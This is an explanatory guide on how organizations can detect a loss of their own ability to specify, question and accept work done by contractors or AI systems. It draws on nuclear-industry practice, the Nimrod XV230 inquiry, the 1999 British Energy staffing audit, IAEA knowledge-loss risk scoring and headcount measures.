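# Detecting an organization's own loss of oversight competence

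## What oversight competence is and why its loss goes unnoticed

Oversight competence is the ability to specify work that others do, question it, and accept or reject it on good grounds. Organizations need it when they buy analysis or engineering instead of producing their own, as when a defence ministry hires a manufacturer to assess an aircraft's safety or a state agency pays a vendor to run its benefits software. They also need it when they give such work to an AI system. It depends on overseers, the staff who check what a contractor or an AI system produces. Overseers retire, change jobs or go years without practice, and an organization can lose most of its oversight competence while its contracts run on schedule.

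The nuclear industry has a developed vocabulary for oversight competence because a company that holds a nuclear licence stays responsible for safety no matter who does the work. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses and inspects British nuclear sites, expects each licence holder to be an "intelligent customer". In *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), a guide for its inspectors, ONR defines this as the capability to understand where and when the organization needs work, specify that work, understand and set suitable standards for it, supervise and control it, and review, evaluate and accept the result. Americans more often say "smart buyer", and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *The Nuclear Regulator's Role in Assessing Licensee Oversight* (2011) uses both terms for the same thing. An organization that accepts work must also have the power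 to refuse it. In a companion guide, ONR says the "design authority", the group inside a licence holder that looks after the integrity of the plant's design, should have formal authority to reject proposed changes.

The early parts of the definition are easy to overlook because a badly framed request leaves no faulty product as evidence. *As Government Outsources More IT, Highly Skilled In-House Technologists Are More Essential*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM by researchers who have worked with American state agencies, describes one agency that had outsourced an advertising campaign for social services. The agency's team knew marketing and social services, but nobody on it had a technical background. The agency had trouble saying which analyses it wanted and could not tell whether a given request meant a small job or a large one. The contractor was reluctant to do extra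 analysis without clear direction.

ONR treats the capability as belonging to the whole organization, although particular people hold it. It prefers those people to be direct employees, but it also accepts "embedded contractors", outsiders who train and work under the licence holder's own arrangements. If only one person has a needed skill, ONR calls that person a "singleton" and looks for a contingency plan.

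### Three depths of skill

Oversight competence has three levels. At the shallowest useful level, an overseer can follow an explanation well enough to repeat what the contractor concluded and why it matters. At the next level, the overseer can also question the explanation, knowing which assumptions the result depends on, which data might be wrong and what the analysis leaves out. At the deepest level, the overseer can redo the work.

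ONR expects a licence holder to be able to question a contractor's work, but not always to be able to redo it. Its example is a case where a contractor has prepared the safety case, the documented argument that a plant is safe to operate. The licence holder must make sure that the contractor has the right qualifications, follows an appropriate method and uses correct data and assumptions. It must understand the limitations of the analysis, "question and challenge" the contractor's work, and be able to lead the presentation of the arguments. It does not need the knowledge to carry out the detailed analysis itself. The design authority guide similarly allows a licence holder to leave specialized knowledge of some systems with outside firms, often the original designers, as long as it can understand their results and what those results imply for the rest of the plant.

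This is a practical concession, since few operators could employ a specialist for every component, but it is open to doubt. Human Factors 101's *The "Intelligent Customer"*, a web page on safety in high-hazard industries, proposes a harder test by asking whether you could do the work yourself if the contractor disappeared, and when you last did it. It also points out that an organization has to know what should be in a safety case to see what is missing from it. The disagreement depends on whether people can keep questioning a kind of work that nobody in the organization still does. Someone who spent ten years building flood models can probably spot a bad one long after they stop building them. A successor who has only read reports about flood models has much less to draw on. If that is right, an organization can meet ONR's standard today by relying on experience that its staff are no longer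 gaining.

Following a clear presentation also looks the same from the outside as questioning it. In a review meeting, an overseer who has only followed the presentation nods in the same places as one who has tested it.

### How the loss happens without anyone seeing it

A hypothetical agency maintains a region's flood defences. In year one it employs twelve engineers, who wrote its flood model, and it hires a consultancy to take over the modelling. The engineers check the consultancy's first results against their own model and report thirty faults. In year three the agency stops maintaining its model because it is now paying for the consultancy's. By year five, seven of the twelve engineers have left, and contract managers fill most of their posts. The agency now finds only ten faults, which the managers take as a sign that the consultancy has learned the job. In year six a surveyor records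 one embankment as half a metre higher than it is, and the agency accepts the report. In year seven the consultancy offers to draft the next specification, and the agency gladly accepts. In year eight the last engineer who worked on the old model retires, and an internal audit confirms that overseers have reviewed and signed every report on time. In year ten the river floods over the embankment that the surveyor recorded incorrectly.

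The agency could miss the gap in its competence without anyone being lazy or dishonest, because it was losing the judgement it needed to notice that gap. The reviewer of the year-six report had to know that embankment heights are a common source of error to see that the report needed a challenge. Most of the engineers who knew this had left, and the report went to a contract manager who did not know it.

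Asking the remaining staff whether they still felt competent would not have helped much. *Dental Practitioners' Skill Confidence, Arousal, and Filling Quality Under Time Pressure* compared dentists' ratings of fillings they had just placed with those of outside assessors and found no association. Most of the low performers overrated their work, and half of the higher performers underrated theirs. *How does the medical graduates' self-assessment of their clinical competency differ* reports the same direction of error among new doctors, with the widest gap where experts judged performance inadequate. Part of the pattern may be a statistical artefact. When two ratings are only loosely related, people who score lowest on one will tend to score nearer the middle on the other, even if good and bad performers are equally good at judging themselves. The dental study acknowledges this and adds that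 task difficulty and test conditions can make accurate self-assessment hard. Whatever the cause, an organization cannot learn about performance from a self-rating that does not track it.

These studies cover clinicians, who see their own work. Overseers are probably in a worse position to judge their own competence. *Development of a diagnostic instrument for the assessment of teaching competencies*, a paper on teachers of medicine, notes that feedback can improve self-assessment and that people judge their practical skills better than their knowledge-based ones. Checking someone else's analysis depends mostly on knowledge, and staff who no longer produce analyses lose the feedback of seeing their own results turn out wrong.

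Paperwork continues even as oversight competence is lost. The best-documented case is the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230, which caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all fourteen people on board. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the aircraft's safety case to its manufacturer in 2004–05. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled his inquiry's finding that the parties signed off the supposedly complete safety case during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon, although 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been properly closed or mitigated. Almost none of the engineers at the aircraft's home base knew that the document existed. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, the ministry accepted the contractor's work with little review or challenge,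 and the inquiry's report described the ministry's monitoring as the "antonym of intelligent".

It is harder to say whether the ministry had lost the skill to ask good questions or had merely stopped asking them. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of the report, describes heavy pressure on resources between 1998 and 2006, including a goal of cutting the defence logistics organization's output costs by 20%. But the report's own summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, puts great weight on a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for thirty years. The two problems call for different remedies, but a signed form looks the same in either case, so only a test of what people can do will tell them apart.

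Audits often miss a loss of oversight competence. Haddon-Cave complained that audits of safety cases tended to check process and ignore substance. He cited evidence from the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a former inspector of railways described auditors who chased paper trails. The inspector attributed this partly to the auditors' lack of skill. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025), a British guide, warns that when a company adds compliance arrangements afterwards, they encourage a culture aimed at the appearance of compliance.

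As a client loses the ability to oversee its contractors, they take over more of the work of oversight, usually without any bad intent. They draft the specification and supply the reports that the client uses to judge them. An article in Communications of the ACM gives an example from Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people on low incomes. In one state, the agency relied on vendor reports that nobody had updated in years. Caseworkers suspected that a recent software change had introduced errors, but they had only anecdotes, and the vendor dismissed them. Outside researchers who happened to be studying the system then found a widespread pattern that only a bug could explain. Separately, software in 29 states and the District of Columbia checked eligibility by household when the rules required a check on each person, and 500,000 people, mostly children, temporarily lost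 their cover. The article argues for hiring more government technologists, so it isn't neutral, but its account of the state with the dismissed caseworkers is first-hand.

Errors that overseers miss in this way may do no harm for years. An embankment built too low matters only when the river rises above it. Until then, each year without a flood looks like proof that the overseers are doing their job, much as thirty years of flying looked like proof that the Nimrod was safe.

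### Four kinds of evidence

Evidence about oversight competence comes in four kinds, which differ in how soon they move and in what they miss.

| Evidence | Examples | Delay | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the organization employs | Vacancies, numbers of qualified staff, single experts | Short; it moves when people leave | A post can have a holder whose skill has faded |
| What reviews staff carry out | Reviews completed, comments sent, faults reported | Varies; sign-offs may never move, and fault counts may fall early | A signature looks the same with or without judgement behind it |
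| How people perform when tested | Redoing a sampled analysis, working without the usual help, finding planted errors | Short, if the organization tests regularly | It covers only the tasks in the test, and people may try harder when they know about it |
| How the work turned out | Failures, repairs, accidents, inquiries | Years | Luck hides poor checking, and the cause is open to dispute |

Safety specialists call a measure that changes before a failure a leading indicator and one that changes only afterwards a lagging indicator. In the flood agency, staff records gave a warning by year five, and a test with known faults would probably have given one soon after. The review records were less useful because the sign-offs never changed and the fall in reported faults from thirty to ten was mistaken for an improvement in the consultancy's work. British inspectors looked at staffing when they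 audited the reactor operator British Energy in 1999. Evidence from outcomes tends to come in an inquiry report. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum links eroded capability to accidents including the fatal fire and explosion at Esso's Longford plant, which followed the transfer of key experts away from the site.

Detecting a loss of competence through testing also requires an earlier score to compare with. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls the loss of an existing skill the most visible of the harms it discusses, because results get worse on assessments that once showed competence. An organization that begins testing after its experts have left has no earlier results, so it learns how good its staff are now but not what it has lost.

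One rule helps in comparing all these measures: an indicator is stronger the less it depends on the competence it measures. The flood agency's shrinking list of faults shows why. The number of faults that overseers report is the number of errors in the work multiplied by their catch rate, the share of errors they find:

faults reported = errors present × catch rate

Suppose the consultancy makes 40 errors a year. In year one, the agency's engineers catch 75% of them and report 30. If the catch rate drops to 25% and the consultancy still makes 40 errors, the agency reports 10. But the original engineers would also report about 10 if the consultancy had improved to about 13 errors. The agency can't tell from the count alone whether the work has improved or the checking has worsened, because the count depends on both the number of errors and the engineers' ability to catch them. If somebody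 plants a known number of errors, the agency can estimate the catch rate from the share of them its engineers find.

By this rule self-assessment is the weakest evidence, though it is also among the cheapest. ONR expects licence holders to run a "health check" on their intelligent-customer arrangements through self-assessment, internal audit and internal assurance, with external assurance as appropriate. External assurance helps, but only to a degree. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency observes that independent inspection agencies are themselves contractors, whose scope the licence holder must define and whose work it must oversee. An organization that can no longer judge its engineering consultants may be no better at judging the firm it hires to examine its engineers. Evidence that is independent of oversight competence can also be weak. A headcount depends very little on that competence, since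 a payroll clerk can count engineers without knowing any engineering, but it is only an indirect measure of it.

The same question arises when AI does the work, because the people who must check the output have often stopped producing it. In 1983 Bainbridge called this an irony of automation: the more a system does, the less ready its operators are to step in when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies this to AI agents and adds that new users may never build the skills needed to take over. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires organizations that deploy high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out, it does not specify how to maintain that competence while AI does the routine work. Green's 2022 survey of 41 government policies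 on human oversight of algorithms, cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), concluded that people are largely unable to provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies give a false sense of security. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists reduced practice and missing feedback among the causes of lost expertise, and separately describes productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI output as an incentive that undermines oversight. Self-report is no more reliable here, since experienced software developers have misjudged even whether AI tools made them faster or slower. A client that loses faith in a contractor can at least hire one of the contractor's engineers, but if an AI system has done the work for long enough, there may be no such engineer available.

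## Listing the expertise to keep and auditing staff against it

An organization can notice that it has lost a skill only if it knew it needed that skill. To be able to notice such a loss, British nuclear licence holders keep a written record, called the nuclear baseline, of the roles, staff numbers and skills they have decided they must keep. Their licences require them to have adequate staff for safe operation and to control any organizational change that could affect safety. According to ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025), another guide for the regulator's inspectors, a company uses the baseline to demonstrate that its staffing is adequate. The baseline is also the reference point for judging a proposed cut or reorganization.

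### Building the baseline

The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum describes a nine-step procedure. The company first decides who runs the baseline. A trained person maintains it, line managers are responsible for its accuracy, and the board monitors the gaps. The company then lists its activities.

The list should start from the organization's activities, not its present staff. Suppose that the flood agency in the previous section had written its baseline in year eight, after its last modeller retired, by recording what each remaining employee did. Modelling would not have been on the list, and every later audit would have missed the gap. If the agency had started from its activities, it would have listed "decide whether a flood model is sound" and found that no employee could do it. ONR guards against staff-based lists by refusing to accept a statement of current staffing as proof that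 the staffing is adequate.

Next the company marks its core, the knowledge and people it must keep inside to stay in control of safety. The core includes the intelligent customer and design authority functions described earlier and an internal group that challenges safety decisions. Contractors who fill a continuing role inside the company go on the baseline, marked as contractors. The company leaves off firms hired for a particular job, such as maintaining a crane, but it still needs someone on the baseline who can specify and judge their work.

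The company then draws its organization chart and defines posts and roles. A post is a position on the chart, and a role is a particular responsibility, so one post may carry several roles. ONR wants the list to continue down the hierarchy until the work no longer affects nuclear safety, because a control-room operator or the writer of a safety case can do as much damage as a director. It also warns against making one person responsible for both an activity and its oversight. The forum adds that the baseline should describe a fully capable organization. If a company instead used the smallest crew that could shut a reactor down safely, it could lose most of its engineers without recording a shortfall.

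Setting the numbers takes some arithmetic. People do not spend all their contract hours on their main work, so the company applies a utilisation factor, the proportion of time for which a person is available to do the job after leave, sickness, training and line management. If the flood agency needs 2,400 hours of checking a year, each overseer has a contract for 1,700 hours and the utilisation factor is 0.7, the calculation is:

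people needed = hours of checking ÷ (contract hours × utilisation factor) = 2,400 ÷ (1,700 × 0.7) = 2,400 ÷ 1,190 = 2.02

The agency needs three posts, because two people would supply only 2,380 hours. The 1,700 hours must be the figure before leave is taken off, or the agency will subtract leave twice and ask for too many people.

The example also shows how much can depend on the assumed utilisation factor. At 0.70, two people fall short by 20 hours a year. If a manager raises the factor to 0.71, they supply 2,414 hours and the third post disappears, though nobody has become more productive. The change would be hard to spot in a spreadsheet. ONR therefore expects a company to keep monitoring whether it has enough people after it has used the factor to design a team, and suggests measures such as backlogs, excessive hours and the quality of finished work. ONR considers a detailed task analysis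 of every activity impracticable and does not ask for one, so a company has to find out from experience whether its number was right.

For each role the company also defines the competence it needs in terms of qualifications, training and experience. ONR says the people in post must realistically be able to do the work to the required standard and have the time to do it, so showing that every role is "covered" is not enough.

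Finally, the company compares the list with the people it has. The forum gives a sample table of eight roles, three of which have a serious weakness and no plan to deal with it. The safety manager is about to retire, retirement also threatens the senior engineer role, and the only engineer has no immediate successor. A headcount would not show these gaps, because the organization needs nine people and has twelve, with the three extra people all in policy and strategy.

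The company then plans how to fix each weakness, for example by training a successor or recruiting. It reviews the baseline at least once a year, and some licence holders do so every quarter. The forum suggests that a weakness that persists through several reviews may mean that the baseline itself is wrong. A company could also draw that conclusion to avoid paying for another specialist, so it should have to explain which activity has changed.

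The industry's own working group developed this procedure with the regulator. It records what practitioners think works but does not compare companies that have a baseline with companies that lack one. The nearest thing to such a comparison is an audit of two companies that had cut staff without a proper baseline.

### The 1999 audit of British Energy

In 1996 the British government privatized its more modern nuclear power stations. The new owner, British Energy, was a holding company with two licensed subsidiaries, one with six stations in England and the other with two in Scotland. Both had cut staff before the sale and soon began further cuts, under programmes named Vision 2000 in the English company and Route 21 in the Scottish one. In 1997 and early 1998 the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, then the regulator, inspected the companies' procedures for managing these cuts. It found the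 procedures generally acceptable but questioned how the companies were applying them where staffing was already low.

British Energy then proposed to merge the two companies' technical teams from 1 January 1999, while keeping two separate licences. The inspectorate refused to agree to the parts of the merger that affected safety until it had audited the companies. They had already made poor submissions for their periodic safety reviews, and promised modifications were late. Some of their technical advice was weak, and they could not make longer-term commitments in areas such as research. The inspectorate had followed up each problem separately, but the problems were so frequent and so alike that it began to suspect a common cause. The audit was meant to find out whether the cuts had reduced the companies' capability and to provide a baseline for judging later changes.

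The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (2000), an American group that opposes nuclear power, reprinted the audit report in a filing with the US nuclear regulator. The group wanted to stop a company half-owned by British Energy from taking over the licence of an American reactor. The group complained that the published report left out much of the detailed reasoning in a leaked earlier version. It had an interest in presenting the harshest picture it could, but even the published findings were severe.

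Eleven nuclear inspectors made up the main team, and others joined them when needed. They began at the English company's headquarters in March 1999, moved to the Scottish company in April and visited the main contractors in May, so that they could examine each relationship from both sides. They interviewed more than 250 people in confidence, speaking to every member of staff at some levels and a cross-section at others, and checked what people told them against company documents. Unlike the earlier inspections, which had covered the procedures for making cuts, this one covered the effects of the cuts.

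The English company had never clearly defined the minimum skills it had to keep, so it was cutting staff without knowing where to stop. Vision 2000 assumed that the company would do less work with fewer people, but the workload had not fallen as planned. Managers filled the gaps with contractors, including former employees who had recently taken voluntary severance. The remaining staff then had to supervise the contractors as well as do their own work. Only one manager had anything formal in writing about what an intelligent customer should do.

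The cuts had also reduced several specialisms to a single expert, and some of these experts had left to work elsewhere. The company struggled to replace them, and the inspectors warned that it could not rely on finding nuclear experts on the labour market whenever it needed them. In one case managers had seen the danger themselves. Only one expert remained in graphite, which makes up the cores of most of the company's reactors, so the managers arranged to spread that person's knowledge to others.

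The Scottish company was ahead in having a register of suitably qualified and experienced people for each technical subject, which the inspectors welcomed. But for some subjects the register listed only contractors. Others had one employee, usually with a contractor as backup, and at least one had nobody. The company aimed to have two people for each post, at least one of them an employee. The inspectors called this a minimum and noted that it would still leave the company vulnerable. They concluded that in some areas the company could not base its safety decisions on the expertise of its own staff.

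The inspectors also expected each subject on the register to have criteria for adding people, requirements for refresher training and a rule for removing anyone who had stopped practising. No section of the company had all of these. An engineer could stop doing a kind of work and still be listed as competent in it.

In both companies some staff were working long hours and not reporting all of them. The records left out this unpaid work, so the shortage looked smaller than it was. Neither company knew how much effort its current workload took, which also undermined its plans for further cuts.

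Both companies had a safeguard that should have prevented much of this. Before releasing staff, managers had to meet preconditions, such as a reduction in the work or the arrival of a replacement. The inspectors found that managers had turned some preconditions into promises. "Provide a trained replacement before release" became "provide training", which has no deadline and could still be under way long after the person had left. The inspectors also found approvals that managers had signed after the employee had left. The Scottish company had at least kept people in post until their planned work had fallen, but unplanned work was then much heavier than expected.

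The inspectors found that the experienced people they met were all of a high standard and proficient in their fields, and that people at every level were committed to safety. An audit that assessed employees one at a time might have passed nearly all of them. The weaknesses were that nobody covered some subjects, only one person covered others, and staff did not have enough time.

The inspectorate required both companies to stop their planned staff cuts until they had shown that their forecasts of work were reliable and that their procedures for managing change would not harm safety. It made 103 recommendations and gave the companies four weeks to produce action plans. It judged that the problems were significant over the medium to long term but did not threaten the immediate safety of the power stations.

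An organization rarely gets a warning this early, and such a warning is hard to prove right. No accident followed that could confirm the inspectors' concerns, and the audit did not test how well anyone checked a piece of work. Its strength is that different kinds of evidence pointed the same way, though any one of them could have had an innocent explanation. The companies had sent in poor safety submissions, their staff confidentially described overwork, their records showed broken preconditions, and the Scottish company's register had empty places.

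The audit also shows the limits of reviewing procedures. A year or two earlier, the same regulator had found the same companies' procedures generally acceptable and expected them to produce adequate staffing if applied rigorously, but the companies did not apply them rigorously. Between the audit and the publication of its report, Britain added the licence condition that now requires companies to control organizational changes that may affect safety.

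### Scoring the risk that knowledge will leave

A baseline tells an organization which roles depend on a single expert, but not which of them to deal with first. The usual answer is a score for each person. The method appears in the IAEA's *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations*, a 2017 guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear body. The Tennessee Valley Authority, an electricity producer owned by the US government, has used it at all three of its nuclear plants and at its corporate office. Each person gets two ratings from 1 to 5, and the organization multiplies them:

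total risk = attrition factor × position factor

The attrition factor measures how soon a person is likely to leave. A person the organization expects to lose by the end of the next financial year scores 5. The score is 4 for a departure in the third calendar year from now, 3 for the fourth, 2 for the fifth, and 1 for the sixth or later. The departure date comes from the employee or is estimated from age and length of service.

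The position factor measures how hard it would be to replace what the person knows. A 5 means the knowledge is critical, unique and undocumented, a replacement would need three to five years of training, and nobody is ready to take over. A 3 means the knowledge is important but is documented or known by others on the site, and a recruit could learn it in one or two years. A 1 means the skills are common and a new recruit would already have them.

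A score of 20 to 25 is high priority and calls for immediate action, including a plan for passing on the knowledge and often a period in which the successor works alongside the expert. Only three combinations of ratings score that high: 5 × 5, 5 × 4 and 4 × 5. A score of 16 to 19 is a priority, 10 to 15 is of high importance, and 9 or below is important.

Here is how four invented specialists at the flood agency would score.

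| Specialist | Situation | Attrition | Position | Total | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embankment engineer | Retires next spring; the only person who knows where crews have repaired the embankments, and has written none of it down | 5 | 5 | 25 | High priority |
| Pump engineer | Leaves in the third year from now; critical skills, partly documented | 4 | 4 | 16 | Priority |
| Survey coordinator | Leaves this year; follows clear written procedures that a successor could learn in months | 5 | 2 | 10 | High importance |
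| Flood modeller | Aged 41 with no plans to leave; the only person who can question the consultancy's model, but last ran a model six years ago | 1 | 5 | 5 | Important |

The method works well for the first three. Using it, the agency goes to the embankment engineer while there is still time to walk the embankments together, and does not put the survey coordinator's imminent departure ahead of the pump engineer's.

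The scoring method fails with the flood modeller, who is probably the agency's most serious weakness. Nobody expected to stay for six years can score more than 5, however rare their skill. Her skill has been fading since the consultancy took over the modelling, but neither factor accounts for the time since she last practised it. Her score might even fall as the agency became less able to check the model. The position factor depends on the employee's unique and critical knowledge, so a manager who noticed that she had forgotten much of it could reasonably lower her rating to 4, which would reduce her total from 5 to 4.

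The IAEA partly corrects for this by advising organizations to plan how to pass on the knowledge of anyone with a position factor of 5, whatever their total, because such people may get promoted or move. An organization that sorts its staff by the total alone will overlook those with low totals. The plan would also come too late for the flood modeller, who would be passing on knowledge she has not used for six years.

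Estimates of the attrition factor from age and length of service work reasonably well for retirement but badly for resignation. The sole experts who left the English part of British Energy went to pursue careers elsewhere, and other employers would want a specialist with a rare skill. An organization would be safer to assume that somebody with a position factor of 5 could leave at any time.

Managers also misjudge the position factor. The IAEA warns that they tend to rate strong performers as having unique and critical knowledge, and it recommends that the management team review the ratings together. Underrating seems just as likely in a department that has come to depend on contractors. A manager who does not understand the flood modeller's work may think she only reads reports and give her a 3.

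The last gap is that individual scores miss any skill the organization has already lost, because nobody is left to score. The IAEA's second tool, a matrix with the required competences across the top and the staff down the side, shows these missing skills. In its example, a unit that trains operators on a simulator needs three people with instrumentation and control skills and has none. The matrix also shows departures that matter only in combination. The unit has the two people it needs in each of its reactor and turbine specialisms, but after the expected moves it will have one in each. An organization that uses individual scores should therefore fill in the matrix first, and add a column for the date when each person last did the work.

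### Surveys, registers and qualification programmes

The baseline, the matrix and the individual scores all depend on knowing what each employee can do. Organizations collect that information in several ways, and the cheapest is to ask employees. The IAEA describes a survey in which employees who are about to leave their positions list their tasks and rate their knowledge on a five-point scale. The scale runs from documented knowledge that more than one person in the department holds to undocumented knowledge that exists nowhere else in the organization or the industry. Colleagues can review the answers, and line managers approve them.

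Such a survey is good at finding work that appears in no job description, like a duty that somebody takes on during every shutdown, but it is much worse at measuring skill. In the studies described in the previous section, clinicians' ratings of their own work did not track its quality, and employees filling in a survey have other reasons to answer inaccurately. The IAEA notes that some people hold back knowledge because they fear the organization will no longer need them, while others believe they know nothing worth passing on. The first group may exaggerate how rare their knowledge is, and the second may leave theirs out.

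Staff who are asked "How well can you assess a flood model?" in a survey have to rate themselves. If they are asked "When did you last run one, and where are the files?" instead, their answers may still be wrong, but an assessor can check them.

A competence register adds a judgement by someone else, usually a manager, of whether an employee meets the requirements for a subject. This avoids relying directly on self-rating, but the manager may not be able to judge. At the Scottish part of British Energy, the inspectors asked for a procedure for cases where the section manager's own technical discipline did not allow a direct assessment. Without one, a manager is likely to ask the employee and sign off on the employee's self-rating.

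Registers also go out of date, as the Scottish one did, because entries usually change only when somebody acts. An engineer who gains a qualification will probably ask for a new entry, but hardly anybody asks to be taken off. A register with no expiry dates will therefore tend to overstate the organization's skills, especially in subjects where contractors have taken over the practice. The inspectors' remedy was for an entry to lapse if the person had not practised for a given period. The organization then has to act to keep a name on the list, and gets a warning if it does nothing.

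Qualification programmes are more demanding, because the organization writes a standard for each kind of overseer and each person has to show an examiner that they meet it. The US Department of Energy, which hires contractors to run its nuclear weapons sites, introduced a technical qualification programme for the federal staff who oversee them. It did so after the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body, called for stronger technical capability in its Recommendation 93-3. As at the flood agency, contractors do the work, and the government employees who accept it may never have done it themselves.

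A written standard has an advantage over a register that a manager fills in, because it requires the organization to state in advance what an overseer must know. It can also raise the competence of people who have never done the work, which a survey or register cannot. But a certificate records that a person qualified on a particular date, so it goes out of date like a register entry unless the programme requires them to qualify again. A standard can also come to emphasize what is easy to examine, such as regulations and definitions, over the ability to notice that a contractor has left something out.

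| Method | Exposure to self-rating | How it goes out of date | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | High, unless it asks for dates and files | As soon as duties or practice change | The employee, then a line manager |
| Register | Moderate; the manager may rely on the employee's word | Names stay on after practice stops, unless entries expire | A manager, perhaps from another discipline |
| Qualification programme | Low | Between one examination and the next | An examiner whom the employer may appoint |
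| Outside audit | Moderate; interviews need checking against records | From the day the auditors leave | A regulator, or a firm that the organization hires |

The last column raises a problem that none of these methods solves on its own. An ordinary organization can usually choose its auditors, limit whom they speak to and end the audit early, none of which British Energy could do. If the department under audit picks the auditor, it may pick somebody friendly, somebody who checks paperwork, or somebody whose firm hopes for a contract. Its staff will also be less frank with an auditor who reports to their manager. At British Energy, for example, unreported overtime came to light largely because people talked about it in confidence.

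Even an internal check can unintentionally lose its independence. The English part of British Energy also used contractors to support its own independent safety assessments, and the inspectors told it to monitor this so that the assessments stayed independent. They praised the Scottish company's rule that audit teams include no one from the area under audit. An organization without a regulator can go further by having its board or funder choose the auditor, and by picking a practising specialist from a comparable organization that does not sell the work in question. It can also let the auditor speak to the contractors, as the inspectors did, because a contractor's engineers often know which client staff ask difficult questions.

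### Evidence of current skill

A good assessor still has to decide what to accept as proof. The inspectors' simplest test of an intelligent customer was to ask whether you could do the work yourself and when you last did it, two questions that Human Factors 101 also recommends. The second is more useful to an assessor because it asks for a date, whereas the first invites a confident opinion. In an appendix on what an intelligent customer needs, which the Nuclear Information and Resource Service reprinted with the report, the inspectors explained that people lose key detail without continuing hands-on practice. They also suggested looking at the kind of work staff routinely do, and thought that working professionals could usually recognize others from the same discipline. If so, that is another reason for the auditor to be a practitioner.

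According to the Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum, some nuclear licence holders apply five tests to the evidence of competence that an employee presents. The evidence must be valid (relevant to the skill in question), authentic (the person's own work), sufficient to cover everything the role requires, and current, which usually means from the last three to six months. The assessment must also be reliable, giving consistent results across people and over time.

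These tests are harder for overseers to meet than for people who produce things. A welder can show a weld, but an overseer produces judgements about other people's work, and it is hard to tell how much of a judgement is the overseer's own. A review that accurately summarizes a consultancy's report may show only that the overseer read the consultancy's own summary. Assessors should therefore apply the authenticity test most strictly.

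An assessor could ask the flood modeller for four things. The first is the last model she built or ran herself, with its files and date. The second is a set of recent consultancy reports with her handwritten or tracked comments, and the changes the consultancy made in response. The assessor should choose these reports, because she would naturally choose her best ones. The third is a piece of work she rejected, or a convincing account of why she has not rejected any. The fourth is a conversation, with nobody from the consultancy present, in which she explains which assumptions the latest result depends on and what is missing from the report.

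A training certificate, a job title or a long list of signed reviews is not enough to show current competence, because someone who has not questioned a model in years could have any of them. If the modeller last ran a model six years ago, her entry on the register should lapse, and the agency should treat the subject as vacant until she has practised again. The entry describes the agency's protection against a bad model, which is currently very weak, so it should lapse even though that may seem harsh on a conscientious employee.

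This evidence still describes work she has already done, under conditions the assessor did not see. To find out how she would perform today, the agency has to test her directly, for example with an unaided drill or planted errors. But the four items take only a day or two of an assessor's time, and they show where a direct test is most urgent.

The baseline for staff numbers should include time for keeping skills current as well as for checking. The inspectors pointed out that staff who maintain their expertise at a professional level have less time to control contractors. The flood agency's earlier calculation allowed only for checking. If each overseer also spends 200 hours a year running models, 990 hours remain for checking. Two overseers would then supply 1,980 hours, which is 420 too few, and three would supply 2,970. The third post, which seemed excessive for a gap of 20 hours, is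 therefore needed to give overseers time for the practice that makes their checking useful.

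## Staff ratios, vacancies and other headcounts

Headcounts are often an organization's first evidence that it is losing oversight competence, because most of the numbers are already in its payroll and contract records. Counting overseers takes no engineering judgement, but it only indirectly measures how well they check the work.

### How to calculate the main counts

Suppose that a national flood agency, larger than the regional one in the earlier sections, has 20 overseers. It pays a consultancy £60 million a year for the work of 100 engineers. Its staffing ratio is:

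overseers ÷ contractor staff = 20 ÷ 100 = 0.2, or one overseer to five contractor staff

The ratio shows how many people's work each overseer has to check. Some organizations instead report contractors as a share of total headcount, which here is 100 ÷ 120, or 83%. Comparing one organization's ratio with another's share is misleading.

The agency spends £60 million on contracts and has 20 overseers, so contract spending per overseer is £3 million. This figure is a proxy for the amount of work when the agency does not know how many people the contractor uses. The agency should adjust it for inflation before comparing years. Spending is also a useful check on the staffing ratio, which may improve when a contractor gives work to an AI system and needs fewer staff, even though the overseers have no less to check.

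The vacancy rate is the number of empty posts divided by the number of posts on the baseline. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* gives a real example from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), whose community care office was approved for 1,571 full-time posts in March 2025. Of these, 552 were empty:

552 ÷ 1,571 = 35%

Officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, that the new office had never reached its intended size. The shortage would have looked much smaller if they had measured it against the office's largest-ever staff. Payroll records can also hide a vacancy, because someone on long-term sick leave still counts as filling a post. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum wants licence holders to manage such an absence as an organizational change if they leave the role uncovered, and it cites the UK Office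 for Nuclear Regulation's suggestion that an absence of more than four weeks is long-term.

The qualified share is the number of people who currently meet the requirements of their role divided by the number of posts. Dividing by the number of people instead gives a higher figure when some posts are vacant. If the flood agency had filled 18 of its 20 posts and 15 of those people were qualified, the share would be 75% of posts but 83% of people. The first figure is the better one to use because it reflects the checking lost to vacant posts.

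Organizations should count years in role separately from years of service. An engineer who moves from pump maintenance to checking flood models after twenty years has long service but is new to oversight. The forum's guide lists the two separately and includes counts of staff with less than one or two years of each.

Turnover is the number of people who leave in a year divided by the average number employed. It is more informative when reported with the number of replacements. GAO (2026) reported that 22 large federal agencies lost nearly 378,000 employees during 2025 and hired about 127,000, or about one new person for every three who left.

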